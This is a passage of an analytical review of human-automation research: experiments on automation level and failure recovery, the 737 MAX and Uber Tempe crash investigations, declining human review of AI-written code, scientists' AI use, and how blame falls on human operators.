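Another experiment, reported in *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, separately varied how the work was divided and how long the machine did its share. Thirty people ran a simulation while watching a gauge. They worked with five levels of automation, and the automation was on for anywhere from none to all of the session. The share of time under automation had little effect on situation awareness or performance in the main task compared with the level of automation. But it was the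 main influence on how heavy the workload felt and how well people watched the gauge. A designer could therefore keep the automation on for longer and have people report that the job was easier, without their understanding it any better.

### More automation, harder falls

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in raising the degree of automation (DOA), which increases when a machine does more of the work at any stage or takes over later stages such as deciding and acting. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve the combined performance of person and machine and reduce the person's workload while the automation works, but to hurt performance more when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls harder. They trace part of the harm from failures to the person's loss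 of situation awareness.

They base this on 18 experiments that three of them had pooled with another colleague in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, the analysis used only the order of the results. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, and gave two conditions the same rank for outcome if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

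τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in outcome)

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest degree and equally well with the other two. All three pairs of degrees differ in automation, but only two differ in performance, and in both of those, more automation goes with better performance. Tau is then 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. The analysis averaged tau over the experiments.

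| Outcome, as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages differ from zero in the expected direction, although the workload result is borderline and the individual experiments had conflicting results. In one of them, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the 30 participants reported more workload as automation increased.

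The averages measure how regularly an effect appeared, not how large it was. In an experiment with only two conditions, a significant difference counts as 1 or −1 and any other difference counts as 0, regardless of size. A designer therefore can't use the table to work out how much routine performance to give up for a safer takeover.

The trade-off looked sharpest when the machine went from supplying information to choosing what to do. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and their results averaged +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less solid because it appears to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, and two of the people who pooled the results co-authored both. The advice drawn from it, that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take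 over matters, is sensible but needs more support.

Good displays might reduce the trade-off. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens argued that automation failures cause fewer problems when the person can see how the automation works. The 2014 analysis had looked for a benefit from clearer displays and found none, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

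Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that these results apply to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students.

| Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau for situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
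| Military personnel, on a futuristic task | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not reported |

Only the airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, and none of the three groups with a result for situation awareness lost any. This is a fair criticism of how widely the pooled results apply, but four experiments are too few to show that the trade-off is absent among professionals. The 2014 paper cites the experiment with airline pilots as an example of the whole trade-off, including worse performance when the automation fails, although the ranking included no value for that experiment's failure performance.

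In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning revisited four studies done in nuclear control-room simulators. For one, from 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how many automatic devices were involved, how long each was active and how often the operators took over from them manually. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

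Airlines have had a similar difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning quote an American report on flight path management, which found that several airlines had written a simple hierarchy of automation levels into their policies, then abandoned it. Pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system on and off separately, so the combinations do not form a single scale. For the same reason, any general law about "more automation" is hard to apply to a whole job.

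The 2009 study used automation that took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when operators had lost touch with the process, using performance data, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed whenever a crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred. But the experiment had not varied the degree of automation, so it could not show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

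The two remaining studies, both from 2002, did vary it. Each tested a computer system that helped operators follow written procedures. In the French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, F(2,10) = 6.80, but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures, so only half of the proposed trade-off appeared. The sample must have been very small, probably six people if each worked under all three conditions, which makes the results weak evidence that automation did no harm. The operators also worked alone and did not have to use the system.

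The other experiment, which became the centre of the dispute, took place at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. Licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system in a full simulator, working either manually or with one of three degrees of help from the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. They did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

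The rise in awareness is less certain than Jamieson and Skraaning's summary suggests. The overall test gave F(3,63) = 2.68, right at the usual threshold for significance. They describe the effect as large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30 (the variation due to automation as a share of that variation plus error). But that figure comes from a narrower test for a steady trend across the four conditions. Partial eta-squared for the overall test is only about 0.11.

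### What failed in the simulator

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the trade-off, mainly because the automation never failed. Jamieson and Skraaning called it a failure when a valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system helping the operators kept working. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, so finding no harm would not be surprising.

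The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation had produced the benefit that was supposed to be offset by worse crew performance later. Jamieson and Skraaning had previously classified the experiment differently. In a 2018 table, they gave it a zero for routine performance and listed no result for performance after a breakdown. Because it is unclear which side of the trade-off the result belongs to, it is hard to use as evidence against the trade-off.

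The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. As Wickens and colleagues object, an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by noting that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. That shows it measures something real, but not that it measures what a person needs to know when taking over.

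The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, F(3,63) = 5.12, a clearer result than the one for situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with the disputed issue. They also suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few to reveal a difference in performance.

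In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about what failed seems the most damaging, because careful measurement cannot show the effects of a failure that did not happen. But their own complaint about student participants is also valid. The experiments therefore support the trade-off for novices doing laboratory tasks, but do not settle whether it holds for professionals in complex work.

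A decisive experiment would use licensed crews and one assistance system at several degrees of automation. It would measure routine performance, then have the assistant give wrong advice or stop working without warning. It would also ask operators about the plant's current state, such as whether a particular valve is open. If crews with more automation did better in routine work, Wickens and colleagues would be right if those crews did worse than the others after the failure, and Jamieson and Skraaning would be right if they recovered equally well, within a narrow margin of error.

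The narrow margin will be hard to achieve. A crew that has seen the assistant fail will expect it to fail again, so each crew can be surprised only once, and the experimenter needs separate crews for each degree of automation. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups requires about 17 crews in each group, and a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64. Few countries could spare that many licensed nuclear crews, so several laboratories may have to run the experiment, using the same failure and the same measures.

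### Dividing a single task

The degree of automation does not describe how well a person's tasks fit together. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, examined this more directly by changing who performed one step of a job. Twelve pilots, who averaged 1,183 hours of flying experience, used a simulator in which they followed a path through the sky, corrected any of five lights and four gauges that left their normal state, and dealt with targets on the ground.

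The pilots always did the first two tasks by hand, and only the targeting changed.

| Condition | Finds and identifies the target | Fires the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Pilot | Pilot |
| Partial automation | Computer | Pilot |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer |

Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials, with a six-minute automated trial after each of the first two. Pilots still had half of the job of supervising even under full automation, because Hancock told them to keep watching the targeting and warned them that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

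Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Taking the firing decision away from them made them about 16% slower at this separate task, but they followed the flight path more accurately. Hancock suggests that pilots who had to watch a computer that could fire by itself kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, where the path and the targets were. The lights and gauges were off to one side.

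That explanation fits both results, although Hancock did not track the pilots' eyes. It also makes the hidden monitoring in the simulation studies more concrete. The machine had taken over all the targeting, which would rate as a tidier division of work on a measure like the coherency percentage. But the pilots still had to check the machine, and this slowed their responses to the gauges.

Both differences only just reached significance. With 12 pilots, the test statistic has to exceed 2.20, and it was 2.28 for response time and 2.25 for the flight path. The comparison with manual flight is harder to interpret because Hancock reports that pilots followed the path least accurately when flying manually, but the printed average error is lower for manual flight (1.19) than for automated flight (1.37).

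Hancock had also predicted that full automation would feel more demanding, because the pilots would be responsible for an action they did not control. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a mismatch between authority and responsibility feels like a burden, and the pilots' ratings showed no difference. But the test was undemanding, because the trials were short, nothing real depended on the weapon, and only one answer about the computer's performance was wrong. In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency had taken about 20 minutes to appear.

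Hancock concludes from these results that pilots should keep control over firing. The results don't establish this, because keeping control made pilots quicker with the gauges but less accurate at flying, which they treated as their most important task. Hancock gives a better reason elsewhere in the paper. A decision to fire can have political as well as tactical consequences, so someone has to be accountable for it, even if the computer would shoot more accurately.

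Hancock also notes that his professional pilots showed fewer effects of automation than the student volunteers in earlier studies. He warns that some of what researchers believe may come from studying people who are new to the task. On this point his experiment supports Jamieson and Skraaning.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments tests a coherent role against an incoherent one. Changing the degree of automation changes how much people do as well as how their tasks fit together. In Hancock's experiment, a pilot who lost the firing decision also had one less thing to do. The results cannot show whether a difference between the conditions comes from the amount of work, the fit between the tasks or the extra monitoring. *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload* (Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of dividing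 procedures between a space crew and automation, including one in which the crew does everything. Those arrangements also differ in how much the crew does.

The airliner's descent could provide a fairer test. One group of pilots would manage the whole vertical side of the flight, and another would have a scattered set of tasks, such as entering some of the altitudes, changing some of the waypoints and extending the speed brakes on request. The experimenter would first time each task, then choose the two sets so that they took equally long and were about equally difficult. Both groups would have the same displays and be responsible for the same outcomes.

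After a long enough stretch of normal flying, part of the automation would fail without warning. The experimenter would record how soon the pilots noticed, how long they took to regain control and what mistakes they made. Both groups would need to face the same failure, and it would have to be one that neither group's tasks made easier to see. A fault in altitude or speed, for example, would give an unfair advantage to the pilots managing the vertical side.

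If the pilots with the connected tasks recovered better, designers would have evidence for accepting some extra work in exchange for a coherent role. If the two groups did equally well, designers could concentrate on workload, displays and the amount of monitoring, which are easier to measure. Bainbridge's objection to an arbitrary collection of tasks might still hold, but it would then be about whether the job is worth having.

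## Accident reports and studies of everyday work

Accident investigators study unplanned failures in which trained people had every reason to do well. Unlike experimenters, who plan the failures they study and make sure nobody gets hurt, investigators cannot repeat the event with the work divided differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has examined two cases in which a company relied on a person to step in when a machine went wrong.

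### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that they pushed the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The original version worked only while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it.

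By Feigh and Pritchett's definition, MCAS had authority over the stabiliser at these moments, while the crew remained responsible for the aircraft. The crew could override MCAS by using the trim switches on the control wheel to stop or reverse it, but it would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. They could also disconnect the electric trim altogether with two cutout switches.

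On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm both. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After an interval with the flaps extended, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered almost all of these inputs but did not fully counter the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

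A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They too countered several inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The job was possible, but even this crew needed some trial and error to do it.

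The Lion Air pilots' flight manual did not describe what they were facing. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a revision that explained the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them after two MCAS inputs, but this was not enough to regain control. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that somebody had switched the trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

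The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines why Boeing had expected pilots to cope with unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

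Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with a shaking control column or disagreeing instruments. Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this rating determined which safety requirements the system had to meet.

In effect, Boeing checked whether pilots could perform one function, but not whether they could perform it while handling everything else the same fault would require. Parasuraman and colleagues had similarly found in the laboratory that people monitored a machine well until they had other tasks to do. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had already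 reported in a joint 2002 study that existing methods were unsatisfactory.

The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions. Its findings therefore show that three crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, but not how much their responses contributed to the crashes. The case is also weak evidence about scattered roles, because the crews of both flights that crashed would probably have survived with the same tasks if MCAS had compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed.

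### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a mapped route while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report anything unusual on a tablet.

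NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, without predicting that she will cross | Still looking down |
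| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was less than four metres from Herzberg when the alert sounded.

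The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that the two systems were incompatible. The operator therefore became the main safeguard in an emergency, and a rough calculation shows how early she had to act. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the police thought possible on that road, about 9 metres per second squared. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, the distance needed to stop is:

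speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.7 × 1.5 + 19.7² ÷ 18 ≈ 51 metres

The car covered that distance in just over 2.5 seconds. Even if the alert had sounded as soon as the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, such a driver could not have stopped in time, though swerving or slowing might have helped. The arrangement worked only if the operator was already watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

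Vasquez was not watching. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and a camera recorded her looking down towards the phone for long periods throughout the trip. According to Fox News, her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app that Uber employees used for work, while the show played on her own phone.

Uber had also weakened the checks on its operators. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber also rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors.

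Vasquez's role was fairly coherent by Feigh and Pritchett's definition, so scattered tasks do not explain this failure. Her duties drew on the same information and served one obvious goal, and she could steer or brake whenever she chose. But the role consisted almost entirely of watching a machine that could need help at any moment without warning, and people can do such a job badly even when it is coherent.

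The criminal case dealt only with the operator. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, while Uber had quickly settled with the victim's family. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023 and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although the company had chosen to disable the Volvo's braking, delay its own system's braking and leave the operator alone in the car.

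### Ordinary flights

Readers of an accident report know how the flight ended and which signals mattered, but the Lion Air crew had to decide which signals to believe while a stall warning shook the captain's control column. Investigators also start with crashes, so they learn much less about people who handle problems successfully. The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight appear in the record mainly because it crashed on the next one. Accident reports can therefore show in detail how a division of work fails, but not how often, or whether another division would fail less.

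The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) used a wider range of evidence in its study for the FAA: accidents, incidents, data from normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. Its members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities, and included Woods, who had described the double bind.

The group found that pilots frequently reduce risks during flights, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Pilots also generally handle equipment malfunctions successfully. But the group observed that most safety data still describe what went wrong, and that few sources record pilots rescuing a bad situation. Someone who proposes to automate a pilot's function may therefore have plenty of evidence about the pilot's mistakes but very little about the accidents the pilot prevented.

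Several of the group's findings agree with Feigh and Pritchett's requirements. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. They also continued to make errors in programming the flight management system and to confuse its modes. Even correct amended clearances from controllers could increase pilots' workload and lead to mistakes if they came too late for the crew to carry out. Features that manufacturers had added to older aircraft increased how much pilots had to know. Some manufacturers called in human factors specialists only after problems appeared late in the design.

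These findings show that the problems occur in real operations, but they do not compare one division of work with another. A pilot might enter the wrong altitude because of an incoherent role, a confusing screen or too little training, and the group found weaknesses in all three areas.

It recommended that airlines emphasise that pilots are always responsible for the flight path, and identify suitable opportunities for them to fly by hand. Pilots need this practice to maintain skills that they would not keep just by being held responsible.

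More recently, the ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, looked at systems that calculate, organise or present information for pilots rather than control the aircraft. It warned that these systems take over many functions pilots used to perform, which may erode pilots' skills, engagement and understanding. Their complexity also makes it harder to notice when information is late or incomplete. That could make any hidden monitoring harder, because a pilot checking the autopilot may depend on information that another system has selected.

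### Reviewing code that machines write

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on and approve before the change is merged into the shared code. When an AI system writes the change, the programmer's work shifts towards directing and reviewing, so software is a useful place to look for the teamwork that automation creates.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The study compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had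 stayed the same. Its main estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the study could not establish how much of it AI had caused.

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

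The volume of pull requests grew so much that percentages alone show only part of the change. The table applies the percentages to a team that started with 100 pull requests, assuming that they cover the same period as the growth in volume.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

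On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they did detailed reviews more often. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. A manager who measured only how much reviewing people did would miss this increase.

Woods had worried that people responsible for a machine's answers would end up accepting every one, and a rise in silent approvals looks like what he feared. The rise could also be harmless, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add, and about half of all pull requests already received silent approval before the change. However, the median size of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

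Reviewers also scrutinised AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI's work were no less likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes as human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals reveal only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. He and colleagues describe the decline in review without estimating its cause, since it happened once, at one company. The decline was partly a deliberate allocation decision, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through automatic review and approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes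 can skip human review and track the code that people no longer examine.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The review rate for people who run fleets of AI agents fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these people already worked with less review than others.

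These counts don't measure whether developers have a coherent role. A developer who decides what a program should do, directs an agent and checks the result may have a clearer view of the whole job than one who used to write a single component. Another may spend the day approving unrelated changes to code they have never worked on. Both could have the same number of pull requests and the same review rate.

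Studies of how well developers understand their code are more relevant. He et al. cite a 2026 study by Martin-Lopez et al. as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' ownership and understanding of their code. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., in which developers found code written with AI's help no harder to maintain. Poor understanding would make a reviewer's job less coherent by Feigh and Pritchett's definition, because each change would require its own background knowledge. But a study would still need to give developers different combinations of tasks to test whether the combination causes the poor understanding.

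### Scientists with more to test

In science, too, AI has moved work towards the stages it speeds up least. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with records of how people used Google's Gemini and an inventory of specialised AI models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported having more untested hypotheses, spending a lot of time checking AI's output and tending to pursue safer questions.

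Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

How researchers check results varies greatly between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, sometimes with another program, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Automating the early stages of research therefore creates different jobs in the two fields, even with the same AI system.

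These figures are scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent users of AI. The figures also don't show who does the extra experiments. In the same productive laboratory, a senior scientist could have more time to think while a junior one has a longer queue of samples.

Records of conversations with AI partly show whether the person or the AI supplies the ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

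The scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required greater expertise, which suggests they chose where to spend their effort. The other two-thirds didn't necessarily go unchecked, because a scientist can verify an answer in a book or laboratory without mentioning it in the chat.

### Where automation left a better job

Scientists who spend the time they save on more research have arguably gained a better job, as long as the extra checking does not use up that time. Automation has also benefited pilots. The 2013 working group credited automated systems with major contributions to safety and precise control of the flight path, at a time when the industry's accident rate was the lowest it had ever been. The group did not separate the effect of automation from that of better training and procedures.

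At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers produced about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, the largest increase of any group. He and colleagues interpret this as a return to hands-on work by managers who had written little code. Managers' tasks are more connected when they can build part of what they decide the team should build, but the number of pull requests doesn't show whether they wanted the work or had time for it.

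Uber's changes after the Tempe crash are a clearer case of a machine making a person's job more manageable. The company made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while Uber's own driving system was in control, and let its own system brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a crash. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The operators still had to watch the road, but pedestrians now had other protection if an operator's attention lapsed for a few seconds.

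## How people, courts and laws assign responsibility

Uber added these safeguards too late to help Rafaela Vasquez, the only person prosecutors charged over the Tempe crash. Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with the same crash and argues that people can easily blame the wrong person. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing on impact. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone because blaming them protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it that way.

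One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Yet the clogged pipe behind the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

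Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that reporters and officials concentrated on the last people to act and neglected those who had designed the control room, run the plant and regulated it. The record only partly supports her, since the same commission also called for better control-room design. She also chose well-known accidents that illustrate her point, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often. Psychologists have tested the idea by describing invented accidents to large numbers of people and varying the details.

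### When a driver and a car both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories both drivers failed, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. In others the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian.

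When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person, by about 17 points out of 100 in one study and 13 in another. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so they do not seem to have blamed the machine less because they thought it was a worse driver.

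The gap arose mainly because participants blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a person.

| The machine's part in a crash that it failed to prevent | Average blame, first study | Average blame, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Sole driver | – | 76 |
| Main driver, with another machine on standby | 68 | – |
| Main driver, with a person on standby | 57 | 60 |
| On standby, with a person driving | 53 | 49 |

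These figures combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility for both the car and its manufacturer. In the first study, a machine that drove into a pedestrian was blamed 11 points less just because the standby driver who also failed was human.

This supports Elish's view that a person's presence can protect the technology. It does not show that blame shifts from the machine to the person, because participants rated each party separately and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. When a jury divides fault in a lawsuit, the shares must add up to 100%, so a smaller share for the manufacturer can mean a larger one for the driver.

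The published version drew on almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The effect did not appear in every story. When the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, participants did not blame the machine any less than the person.

Awad and colleagues also did not vary how hard it was for the person to step in, although limited control is central to Elish's claim. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* addressed this more directly. Participants read about a crash involving a driver called Robyn and rated how responsible Robyn, the partly automated car and its manufacturer were. They also rated how aware Robyn would have been and whether Robyn could have taken control successfully. They recognised that Robyn had become less able to avoid the crash, but still mainly blamed Robyn.

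Being a supervisor also seems to attract blame. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, when an AI system or robot worked under supervision rather than fully autonomously, participants judged its supervisor more responsible for its wrongdoing and everyone else who might be liable for the machine less responsible. A company that appoints a supervisor may therefore escape some blame even if the supervisor can do little. When the wrongdoer was a human worker, participants judged both the supervisor and the employer more responsible if the worker was supervised.

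In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, with no bias in favour of machines. Their three studies had 628 participants and covered automated driving, medicine and military decisions. The result agrees with what Awad and colleagues found when one driver was at fault. But Awad and colleagues also found that people went easier on the machine when it made a mistake and the person missed it, which is how supervised automation usually causes harm.

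### Doctors who disagree with a machine

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses something an AI correctly finds could be worse off legally than one who misses it without AI.

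AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the figures for the 1,334 participants. The radiologist missed the brain bleed in both scenarios, but 72.9% held the radiologist liable when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

The radiologist had full control over the diagnosis and could examine the scan, so this is not quite a moral crumple zone. The AI's correct answer seems to have raised the standard people held the radiologist to. It may also have made the abnormality look easier to find than it was.

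Participants became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. Telling them that half of the AI's positive findings were false cut the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%. This may not have made their judgements fairer, because a careful radiologist has a strong reason to look again every time if half of the warnings about brain bleeds are correct.

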